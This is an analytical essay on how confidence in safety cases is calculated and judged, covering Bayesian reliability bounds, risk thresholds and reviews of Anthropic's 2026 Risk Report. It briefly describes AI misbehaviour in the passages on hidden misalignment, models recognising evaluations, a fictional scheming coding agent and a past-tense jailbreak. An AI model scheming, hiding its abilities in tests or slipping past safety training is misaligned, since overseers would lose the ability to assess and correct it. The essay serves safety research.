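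### When the hazard list is almost certainly incomplete

Another counterexample involves a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because its developer has eliminated the known hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list of hazards is complete:

| Confidence in the hazard list | Calculated confidence in safety |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
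| 0.1% | 86.4% |

The network starts with 90% confidence that the developer has eliminated the listed hazards. Its results imply that even a list known to be incomplete has only a 4% chance of undermining the argument, so the final figure can't fall below 0.9 × 0.96, or 86.4%. The network's designers called the underlying table of probabilities "very arbitrary".

A system can be safe even if its hazard list is incomplete, so the 86% figure could be correct. But an assessor would need some other reason to believe it, and the argument doesn't include one.

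### Checking the argument before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby replied to the review in the December 2025 report that set out their new calculation rules. They concede that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, but they argue that nobody should calculate confidence until reviewers have judged the argument sound. A subclaim with 5% support would fail that check, as would a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete. The developer would have to fix the problem before anyone calculated an average that could hide it.

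This deals with the extreme cases, but the protection comes from the reviewers rather than the new rules. Any of the twelve methods could include the same instruction to check the argument first.

The reply is weaker when a claim is only moderately doubtful. Suppose reviewers accept twenty subclaims as true, with 95% confidence in nineteen and 60% in the last. The equally weighted average is 93%, compared with 95% if all twenty were equally strong. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that calculating confidence reveals such weak spots. Someone who reads the twenty separate figures will see this one, but someone who reads only the average will hardly notice it.

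For the hazard list, their rule multiplies the 90% by the confidence that the list is complete. This gives 89.9% when the list is almost certainly complete, and would give 0.09% for the case in the last row of the table. (They print 0.009% because they misquote NASA's 0.1% as 0.01%.) The result is now too low, because the rule treats the system as unsafe whenever the list is incomplete.

On the counting of hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby average two subclaims, one at 95% confidence and one at 50%, to get 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten subclaims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and say that a developer who split a series of tests into ten parts would have less confidence in each part. But NASA's example splits up hazards, and the evidence about each one can be as strong as before. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method offers a better answer, weighting each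 subclaim by its share of the risk. If the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replace, the average stays at 72.5%.

### Does calculated confidence predict safety?

Graydon and Holloway argue that a number whose quality is unknown may be riskier than a verbal judgement because readers are likely to trust it more. This is their answer to a possible defence of these methods, that someone has to judge confidence and an imperfect calculation is better than nothing. Their argument is a good reason for caution, but verbal judgements, including the soundness check that Bloomfield and Rushby rely on, need evidence too.

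A counterexample shows that a method can fail but doesn't show how often, so Graydon and Holloway suggest further tests. Researchers could give several people the same argument and method, and see whether they reach similar results. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always answered "medium confidence" would pass. A historical study comparing the confidence calculated for many systems with their later accidents would be more informative. If systems with higher scores didn't have fewer accidents, the scores wouldn't be measuring confidence in safety.

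None of the later work discussed here includes such a study. Bloomfield and Rushby cite surveys and interviews in which few participants showed much enthusiasm for quantitative methods, but they cite no comparison of calculated confidence with later outcomes.

The study would be difficult because accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential. Suppose researchers obtained 100 safety cases rated at 90% and 100 rated at 99%. If the ratings were accurate, about ten top claims in the first group and one in the second would be false, a large enough difference to notice. To tell 99% from 99.9%, they would need about a thousand cases in each group. They would also have to find out which claims were false, and a dangerous flaw can go years without causing an accident.

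## Claims that no available test can settle

Some safety claims concern flaws that can go years without causing an accident, so no affordable series of tests is likely to produce a failure. Other claims are about the future, such as whether criminals will use an AI system for a major attack next year. Still others can't be tested directly without risking a catastrophe, since a direct test of whether an AI system could help a terrorist group start a pandemic would mean letting one try.

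More testing helps a little with rare failures. Waiting will settle a claim about next year, but too late for anyone deciding today. When the test would kill people, neither more testing nor waiting is acceptable, so developers rely on substitutes, each of which rests on its own assumption.

### Why nobody can test an airliner for long enough

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the failure rate must be no more than about one per billion flight hours.

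Suppose engineers test a system for n hours without a failure and know nothing else about it. By Laplace's rule, the chance that it survives one more hour is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it survives another n hours is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × 2n/(2n + 1) = (n + 1)/(2n + 1),

or about 50%. Even a billion hours of perfect testing would therefore give only an even chance of another billion hours without a failure. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, and running 1,000 copies of the system at once would still take more than a century.

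Airliners are nevertheless very safe. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the way engineers design and check the software gives them confidence, before any flight testing, that it has few or no critical faults. They then need much less evidence from the tests, but they also have to justify their prior confidence.

### Taking the worst beliefs that fit

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Few assessors can defend anything so detailed. An assessor might have good reasons to be 90% confident that a system has no faults, but no idea how often it would fail if it had any.

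In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The analyst then considers every prior that agrees with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst answer. Before any testing, this gives an upper bound of x + y − xy on the chance of failure on the next demand, which is 10% for this assessor.

Now suppose the system handles 1,000 demands without failing. If a faulty system would fail on a fraction q of demands, the chance of failure on the next one is

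0.1 × q × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰].

The assessor hasn't said anything about q, so the analyst looks for the worst value:

| Failure rate if the system is faulty | Chance of 1,000 successes if it is faulty | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.005 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.9 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.01 in 100,000 |

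The worst-case failure probability is intermediate, about 1 in 960, because a much worse system would almost certainly have failed already and a much better one is unlikely to fail next time. This value gives a bound of about 4 in 100,000 on the chance of failure next time. Laplace's rule, with no prior confidence in the system, would give about 100 in 100,000.

Doubling the number of successful demands roughly halves the bound. Raising the prior confidence from 90% to 99% cuts it to about a tenth, so better evidence that the system is faultless can lower the bound as much as thousands of extra tests. An assessor who claims 99% when only 90% is justified therefore gets a bound about a tenth of what it should be.

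The worst prior depends on the question. For the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands, the worst failure rate is about 1 in 1,400, and the bound is 2.6%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and set of results.

For an airliner, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough if engineers start with 95% confidence that there are no critical faults. The chance of a failure is then at most 1.3% in the next 10,000 hours and 3.6% in the next 100,000. These bounds are low mostly because of the prior, since 95% confidence that there are no critical faults already implies at least a 95% chance that the system will never fail because of one. The bound for the next hour is about 2 in a million, roughly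 2,000 times the target.

One answer is that tests before entry into service only have to justify confidence in the first few months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than in the whole life of the fleet. The hours those aircraft fly without failure then justify confidence in the next period. This is sensible, but the early flights that supply the evidence carry passengers.

### When one failure leaves no confidence at all

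Suppose the system in the worked example fails once in its 1,000 demands. It can't be faultless, so the assessor's 90% no longer counts. The remaining 10% was for a faulty system with any failure rate, and the worst prior puts all of it on a system that fails almost every time. Such a system would be extremely unlikely to succeed 999 times, but this prior allows no other explanation of the result. The lowest possible chance of success on the next demand is therefore zero.

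Salako and Muhammad showed in November 2025 that no number of successes can raise the bound above zero whenever the assessor has divided the possible failure rates into only two ranges and the tests include at least one failure. They reject the complaint that this is too cautious, arguing that the method can use only the beliefs the assessor has justified.

They are right about the mathematics, but nobody who watched 999 successes would believe that the system nearly always fails. A result of zero is better read as a sign that the assessor has left something out. Suppose the assessor had also given a 9% chance to a failure rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a 1% chance to something worse. After the same single failure, the chance of failure on the next demand would be at most about 1.1 in 1,000.

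Even with enough ranges, caution requires observing many more demands. In one of Salako and Muhammad's comparisons, the aim is 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. An assessor whose prior treats all failure rates as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without failure. An assessor who states only how much probability that prior gives to each of three ranges needs 46,861. If there is one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

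### Tests that succeed or fail together

All these calculations assume that each demand is independent of the last. That is reasonable for an emergency system that acts rarely and resets in between, but less so for a self-driving car, which might make a series of mistakes when road conditions suddenly change.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let assessors include their doubts about whether tests are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the chance that one failure follows another. The assessor gives one probability that successive results are positively correlated and another that they are negatively correlated, and the analyst again takes the worst prior that fits. If both probabilities are zero, the result matches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

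Suppose software fails on 1 in 100 demands on average. If failures are independent, it has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of handling 1,000 demands without failing. But if each failure has a 90% chance of being immediately followed by another, failures come in runs of about ten with long gaps between them, and that chance rises to 36%. A record without failures is then weak evidence that the software is reliable. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

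Their follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can eventually lose confidence as successes accumulate. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a system fails independently on 1 in 10,000 demands. The assessor gives the other 10% to the possibility that it fails on 1 in 100, in runs of about 10,000 failures separated by about a million successes. After 10,000 successful demands, confidence in the lower failure rate falls to 77%, and after 30,000 it falls to 32%. At the lower rate, the system should have failed about three times by then, whereas 30,000 successes in a row would be common if failures came in long runs.

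A few isolated failures would have been more reassuring than none, because they would have shown that failures don't come in long runs. Salako and Zhao find that the same can be true in real assessments, though in some situations assuming independence does no harm. They recommend working out how much confidence an assessor needs to have before testing starts, because testing is futile without it.

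### Proxies for harm that nobody can observe

Even a very long series of tests can't directly measure a future or catastrophic event. Developers therefore use a proxy, something measurable that they expect to be related to the harm. For example, they might measure how well an AI system solves hacking exercises to judge how much it would help real criminals. The claim then depends on the assumption that the two are related, which the exercises can't show.

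Jackson and colleagues describe a gap between what most AI evaluations measure and what risk models need. Evaluation designers want results that others can reproduce and compare, so they use controlled, simplified conditions. Risk models need evidence of what happens when attackers adapt, circumstances vary and an attack takes many steps. Jackson and colleagues suggest that analysts rely so heavily on expert judgement partly to make up for this gap.

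A proxy usually gives stronger evidence in one direction than the other. If an AI system tries hard and fails at tasks much easier than a real attack, that is good evidence that it couldn't carry out the attack. If it succeeds, it may or may not be dangerous, but the developer has lost a reason for confidence.

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. METR (2026) could not find one because the model solved too many of the tasks, including some that no public model it had evaluated had solved. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on the model's mistakes in difficult tasks, but also on past trends and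 information from Anthropic.

### Checking part of a risk model

Analysts can check a flood risk model against records of past floods, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes, and even near misses are poorly documented. Validating a model of AI risk would therefore require the disasters it is meant to prevent. The workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe didn't resolve this dilemma, but participants suggested checking the parts of a model that can be checked. Tests of LLM panels are similarly limited, since they can rule out a bad estimator but can't prove that another is good.

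One option is a randomised trial of how much an AI system helps novices, often called an uplift study. Researchers give some novice hackers unrestricted access to the system and others only ordinary tools, then set both groups the same challenge. They can then compare the difference in success with the figure experts put into the risk model. Jackson and colleagues recommend making this comparison before adding the trial's results to the model, since otherwise the results can't serve as an independent check.

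Such trials need to be large. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed without the AI system and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the AI might have made no difference. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 20%. If a developer reported "no significant uplift" from the smaller trial, that result would mainly reflect the trial's small size.

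Even a large trial measures only one step, with volunteers and a harmless task. It can show that experts badly misjudged how much the AI helps with that step, but not how many people would attempt a real attack, how a determined group would do over six months, or what a skilled attacker would gain. For biological weapons, the researchers also can't ask anyone to complete the dangerous steps, so they need another assumption about how success at a safe substitute relates to success at the real step.

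Varying the inputs, known as sensitivity analysis, needs no new data. Here is an invented risk model for a major attack:

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups able to try | 10 | 3 to 30 |
| Chance that each tries in a given year | 1% | 0.1% to 5% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 2% to 10% |

The best guesses imply one successful attack every 200 years. Varying only the chance of success across its range changes this interval to between 100 and 500 years, while varying only the chance that a group tries changes it to between 40 and 2,000 years. With all three inputs at the bad end of their ranges, the interval is about 7 years, and with all three at the good end, it is nearly 17,000 years.

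The analyst learns that the result depends most on how often groups try, and that quoting "once in 200 years" alone would mislead. But the ranges are judgements too. If the true chance that a group tries is 20%, or if the model leaves out attacks by a single person, the analysis won't show it. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are sparse, plausible changes in the inputs can completely alter the conclusion.

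### What Anthropic judged and how it worded its confidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what an argument looks like when it has to rely on such substitutes. One part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning the danger that a model with harmful goals or tendencies acts on them where it could do great damage. It makes eight main claims, including these:

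| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's wording | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Models have strong covert abilities | "Unlikely" | Whether the models showed their full abilities in tests |
| Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | "Very unlikely" | Whether the methods of looking for it would have found it |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did | "Somewhat likely" | How safeguards would perform against a threat that nobody has observed |
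| The analysis of possible threats | "Sufficient" | Whether an important threat is missing |

Tests inform several of these judgements but don't settle any of them. Anthropic says that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow. The claim about threats is a sideclaim, and no experiment can show that a list of threats is complete.

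Four claims support the conclusion that undiscovered, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Two, based on experience with earlier models and on Anthropic's assessment of the current ones, make it "unlikely". The other two, based on experiments with deliberately harmful training and on a review of the actual training, make it only "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent, but much less so if a well-hidden problem could escape the assessments of both earlier and current models.

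The words also allow a wide range of probabilities. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards wouldn't stop it could be 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%. If "very unlikely" means 1% instead, the chance is 0.4%. (The chance of an actual catastrophe would be lower, since a misaligned model might never attempt one.) Readers could reasonably accept one of these figures and reject the other.

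The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated this risk "low" overall, up from "very low" in February. The article also covers the disclosure that the filters had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Testing the filters themselves would not have corrected anyone who assumed they were always on.

### What outside reviewers could check

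Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, and they describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the reasoning but couldn't check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

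METR had much more access when it reviewed the part about AI automating research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this risk, so it disagrees with Anthropic about an important premise behind the rating.

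Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement, but it would at least have let other experts offer their own interpretations.

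METR was harsher about the automation section of the previous report, which Anthropic had published in February as the first under version 3 of its safety policy. METR (2026) agreed with that section's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before it could automate all of it.

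METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Someone who saw only that METR and Anthropic both said "very low" could easily have mistaken their agreement for an endorsement of Anthropic's argument.

METR also relied on later experience in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) judged the risk "very low but not negligible", though it thought several subclaims were weak. It was more confident in this judgement because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

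Those quiet weeks are weak direct evidence about catastrophes. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would be a more than 98% chance of getting through eight weeks without one. The quiet weeks are better evidence if smaller incidents usually come first, but that is another assumption, and it would fail for a model that was waiting for a good opportunity to cause harm. This evidence also arrives only after release, so it can't inform the decision to release the model.

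### Testing the people who decide

When no test can settle a claim, much depends on whether the person approving the system understands the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that a safety case is no longer evidence that anyone understands it. Developers are under pressure to move quickly, and AI can now write documents that look coherent even if nobody has thought them through. In August they proposed a way to assess understanding directly.

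The method starts with a document, the Understanding Basis, which has to show that the safety argument is consistent and supported by facts and evidence. It must also show that the argument agrees with outside sources, or explain why it doesn't. The document lists the argument's "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that aren't strictly true but may be true enough for the decision. Treating software demands as independent could be one, and the document would have to explain why that is close enough to the truth in this case.

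The person deciding then makes a Personal Understanding Statement, which is a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. It covers the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and how that decision is framed. For each, the decision-maker has to show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

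An examiner might ask an executive which results in the Anthropic report would change if models often recognised evaluations, and how much that would change the overall rating. An executive who had read only the summary would struggle to answer. One who had read the whole report might too, if they had accepted "very unlikely" without asking what it meant.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The danger was that the agent might be scheming. Working through the method changed the safety argument, the system and the decision. One challenge they considered was that switching off the agent would not remove code already in the robots the company had sold, so a promise to take the AI offline quickly would leave part of the danger in place.

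They also applied the method to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much greater. Direct measurements are scarcer there, so they had to rely more on theoretical arguments. They suggest that if people can't understand a highly advanced AI system, that fact is itself useful to a decision-maker.

The trials show that people can produce these documents and devise the tests, but no decision-maker has taken the tests, so nobody knows whether the tests separate people who understand a system from people who are good at talking about it. Passing also wouldn't make the safety claim true. Lord Kelvin could have explained and defended his argument about the age of the Earth and made predictions from it, but his list of things he didn't understand would have omitted radioactivity.

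## Choosing which assumption to check and when confidence is enough

People improving a safety case have limited time and money, so they have to choose which doubts to investigate first. Confidence figures can guide that choice even if nobody trusts their absolute values. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are most useful for comparisons and "what if" experiments.

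### Finding the premise that matters most

Multiplying confidence in the three subclaims of the seven-day example gave 22%. A sensitivity analysis shows how far each subclaim could raise that total:

| Subclaim | Confidence now | Total if this rises to 90% | Total if this is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 48% | 41% | 45% |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 81% | 24% | 27% |
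| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 56% | 35% | 39% |

The developer gains most by improving detection, even if the original figures were much too high. If all three were ten points lower, the total would be only 12%. Raising detection to 90% would then bring it to 29%, compared with 24% from improving the shutdown and 16% from improving the revision. The order could change if the errors differed between subclaims, for instance if detection were actually 85% and revision 50%. No single improvement is enough, since even perfect detection leaves the total at 45%.

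Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give an example with two separate arguments for the claim that an algorithm is correct. Engineers are 90% confident that they ran their tests properly, but even proper tests give the claim only 17% support. They also have a mathematical proof that would establish the claim if the proof is correct, but nobody has checked it, so they are only 50% confident in it. Together, the tests and the proof give about 58% confidence in the claim. Becoming certain about the tests would add less than one percentage point, while a review that raised confidence in the proof to 90% would bring the total to 92%.

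The most important premise may not appear in the argument at all, because evidence in many places can depend on one person or instrument. Hobbs and colleagues describe a safety case that had already been issued when its developers learned that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it. To find such weak points earlier, they recorded who had produced and approved each item of evidence in an example safety case for a train control system, and when. Their program flagged an approver, Jane Green, for signing off a 29-page report in under three hours. She had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by about 68%. The result is useful even though three hours is arguably long enough to read 29 pages, because asking a second person to check her work would take little effort.

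### Ranking the doubts

Sensitivity analysis leaves out how likely a doubt is to be justified and how much work it would take to find out. Barrett and colleagues include both in a procedure for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. The developer starts with any that could make the reasoning unsound, then turns to any that would force large changes to the system or the argument, since those changes could make other work obsolete. It ranks the rest by a score:

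score = (chance that the doubt is justified + rise in confidence if it is unfounded) / effort.

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the developer can give them different weights. Barrett and colleagues try the formula on two doubts about the seven-day claim, using invented numbers. They include the sideclaim about delays, so confidence starts at 17%:

| Doubt | Chance that it is justified | Rise in confidence if it is unfounded | Effort | Score |
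|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks go unnoticed for weeks | 75% | 8 points | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers resist a shutdown | 65% | 3 points | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The order is sensible, but the effect on confidence barely changes the scores because it is so small compared with the chance that the doubt is justified. A doubt that was 90% likely to be justified but had no effect on the claim would score 1.5 for the same effort as the first doubt, and would rank first. Barrett and colleagues notice the imbalance and recommend trying different weights. Multiplying the chance that a doubt is justified by its effect on confidence would be better, because a doubt with no effect would then score zero.

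The inputs also need to be consistent with each other. In the example, dismissing the first doubt raises confidence in detection, given the evidence, from 60% to 85%. The confidence levels that could follow an investigation, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the assessor's starting confidence. If there is only a 25% chance of dismissing the doubt, confirming it must therefore lower confidence from 60% to about 52%. That is far too high for a developer that has just learned it can miss attacks for weeks, so either the initial 60% or the 75% chance of confirming the doubt was too high.

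### When a check is worth its cost

Decision analysts use a stricter test, the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the decision-maker learns something first. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* that, in a choice between policies, the benefit comes from a lower chance of choosing the wrong one. Information that couldn't change the choice therefore has no value.

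Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from releasing an AI system if it can shut the system down in time when necessary, and lose $400 million on average if it can't. Holding the system back gains and loses nothing. If there is a 30% chance that the developer can't shut the system down in time, the expected value of release is 0.7 × $100 million − 0.3 × $400 million = −$50 million, so the developer should hold it back. Release is worthwhile only if that chance is below 100/(100 + 400), or 20%.

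The developer could run an unannounced drill that actually takes an existing product offline, at a cost of $20 million. The developer has a 90% chance of passing if it can shut down in time and a 20% chance if it can't. The overall chance of a pass is 0.63 + 0.06, or 69%, and a pass lowers the chance that it can't shut down in time to 0.06/0.69, or 9%. The developer would release the system after a pass and hold it back after a failure. This policy brings in an average of 0.63 × 100 − 0.06 × 400, or $39 million, so the drill is worth nearly twice what it costs.

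A staff survey would cost almost nothing. Suppose it has a 60% chance of an encouraging result if the developer can shut down in time and a 40% chance if it can't. An encouraging result lowers the doubt to 22%, and a discouraging one raises it to 39%. Both are above 20%, so the developer would hold the system back either way and the survey is worthless, though a ranking that rewards low effort could easily put it first. (Two independent surveys might be worth running, because two encouraging results would bring the doubt down to 16%.)

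These calculations are no better than the probabilities and dollar values that someone has to supply. But anyone can ask, before starting a check, which result would change the decision.

Checks also take time. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, take delay into account when comparing ways to test chemicals for toxicity. People may remain exposed to a chemical while a long study runs, so a quick test can be more valuable than a slow one that removes more uncertainty. They also cite an early analysis which found that lifetime studies in rodents weren't cost-effective for most chemicals. A developer investigating an AI system that is already in use faces a similar problem, because customers and criminals can keep using it during the investigation.

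### Setting the threshold

The 20% limit in the example comes from the stakes. If B is the gain from releasing a safe system and L is the loss from releasing an unsafe one, release is worthwhile when the doubt is below B/(B + L). If the loss were $10 billion instead of $400 million, the limit would fall to 1%. At $10 trillion it would be 1 in 100,000, which is far less doubt than anyone could justify by judgement. The developer may then do better to lower the stakes, for instance by releasing the system to a few customers first.

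Holding a system back can also do harm. If hospitals would use the system to fend off attacks and would lose $50 million without it, the limit in the original example rises from 20% to 30%.

The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the developer would pay only a quarter of the $400 million, and other people would bear the rest. If the developer counts only its own losses, its limit is 50%, so it releases the system despite 30% doubt and expects to gain $40 million. Running the drill first would add only $17 million to the expected gain, less than the drill costs, so the developer skips it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set limits when the public bears the risk.

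Regulators disagree widely about the limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Some regulators use two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In between, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

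A limit on risk also needs a rule for how sure the decision-maker must be. Hagiwara and colleagues describe a decision-maker who acts against a chemical only if even the 5th percentile of the risk estimate is above the target, leaves it alone only if the 95th percentile is below the target, and otherwise asks for more data. If no available test can narrow the range, this decision-maker can never decide, whereas one who weighs costs against benefits always can.

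### Why ranking safeguards is easier

Choosing between safeguards usually takes weaker evidence than declaring a system safe. Suppose a risk model estimates a 1% yearly chance of a major attack, which safeguard A would cut by 50% and safeguard B by 30%. If the true chance is 0.1% or 5%, A is still better, because the error affects both options equally. But the same error could easily decide whether the system meets a regulator's limit, so Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a limit may require cautious upper estimates.

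The ranking can still be wrong if the risk model leaves out something that one safeguard affects more than the other. Suppose there is also a 2% risk from insiders, which B would cut by 30% and A wouldn't affect. B would then remove 0.9 percentage points of risk and A only 0.5. A company also needs to know the absolute risk to judge whether either safeguard is worth its price.

### The case for and against a number

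Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable once they have estimated it. Setting a limit in advance makes this harder. It also makes it more likely that someone will act on the estimate, and lets a company hold different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to the same standard. Even without a numerical limit, a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a system.

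The main objection to a precise risk limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably, so comparing an estimate with the limit makes the estimate look more reliable than it is. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Confidence calculations are just as easy to manipulate, because a developer can raise its confidence score by calling its subclaims diverse.

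According to Jackson and colleagues, California's frontier AI law requires developers to assess risks that could "plausibly contribute" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't specify a numerical probability. Two companies could both follow the law and still disagree greatly about what is plausible.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that numerical limits on risk inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. Companies would use these limits to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A capability threshold is the level of ability beyond which a system needs stronger safeguards.

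This seems right, but a bad score can count for more than a good one. Developers want good scores, so a good score may partly reflect favourable choices in the calculation, while a bad one is strong evidence of a problem. Missing the target could therefore trigger an outside review or a decision by the regulator, both of which Koessler and colleagues suggest as possible consequences of exceeding a limit. Meeting it shouldn't excuse the developer from any other requirement.

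### When to reopen the judgement

A safety claim can become doubtful even if the system hasn't changed. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has handled traffic lights well for many hours in the United States and Europe. It then encounters one of Québec's horizontal traffic lights with square lamps, or follows a truck carrying traffic lights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that testing before release can't anticipate every failure. Its example is that people can get around a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

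When a developer replaces a model with a more capable one, evidence that the old model couldn't do something no longer counts for much, though evidence about staff and procedures may still hold. A new kind of incident, even a harmless one, is a reason to doubt that the list of hazards was complete, so it affects every argument that relies on the list. If an assumption fails, the developer should look for everything else in the safety case that depends on it, as with the badly calibrated test equipment.

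For automated vehicles, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes a system of measurable safety indicators, each with its own limit. When an indicator crosses its limit, engineers look for the root cause. They may then need to correct an assumption, restructure the argument or revise the framework behind it.

The release decision can help set these limits. After the successful drill, the doubt about the shutdown was 9%, and release stops being worthwhile at 20%. In odds, that is a rise from about 0.095 to 0.25, or a factor of about 2.6. If the stakes haven't changed, a single incident would reverse the decision if it is at least 2.6 times as likely when the developer can't shut down in time as when it can. Several weaker signs could together have the same effect.

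Monitoring everything isn't practical. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles to continuously updating a safety case, including too much evidence from deployed systems and a lack of common standards for revising the argument. Staff may also hesitate to raise an alarm if every alarm takes the product offline. The developer can make this hesitation less likely by deciding in advance which restrictions will apply during a review.

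### Showing decision-makers what the figure depends on

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a visual summary with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. They would state the chance of failure rather than the chance of success, because people take more risks when they hear the chance of success. For example, patients are more likely to accept a drug if they are told it has a 90% chance of no side effects than if they are told it has a 10% chance of side effects. They also suggest testing the summary in a randomised trial, with people other than its designers collecting the feedback.

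An executive still can't tell from four ratings which premises matter most. For the seven-day claim, a short note could make this clear: "We have about a 78% chance of missing at least one deadline. Our largest doubt is whether we would notice a new attack within a day. Even if we were certain to notice it in time, we would still have a 55% chance of missing one of the other deadlines." The note should also say which figures come from tests and which from someone's judgement, and that the figures leave out delays between the tasks.

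In their later work on decision-makers' understanding, Barrett and colleagues would have the executive ask, for each part of the safety case, whether they understand it and whether their decision depends on understanding it. An executive may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on a premise the executive only partly understands, they have to learn more, give a good reason for trusting someone who does understand it, or decline to decide.
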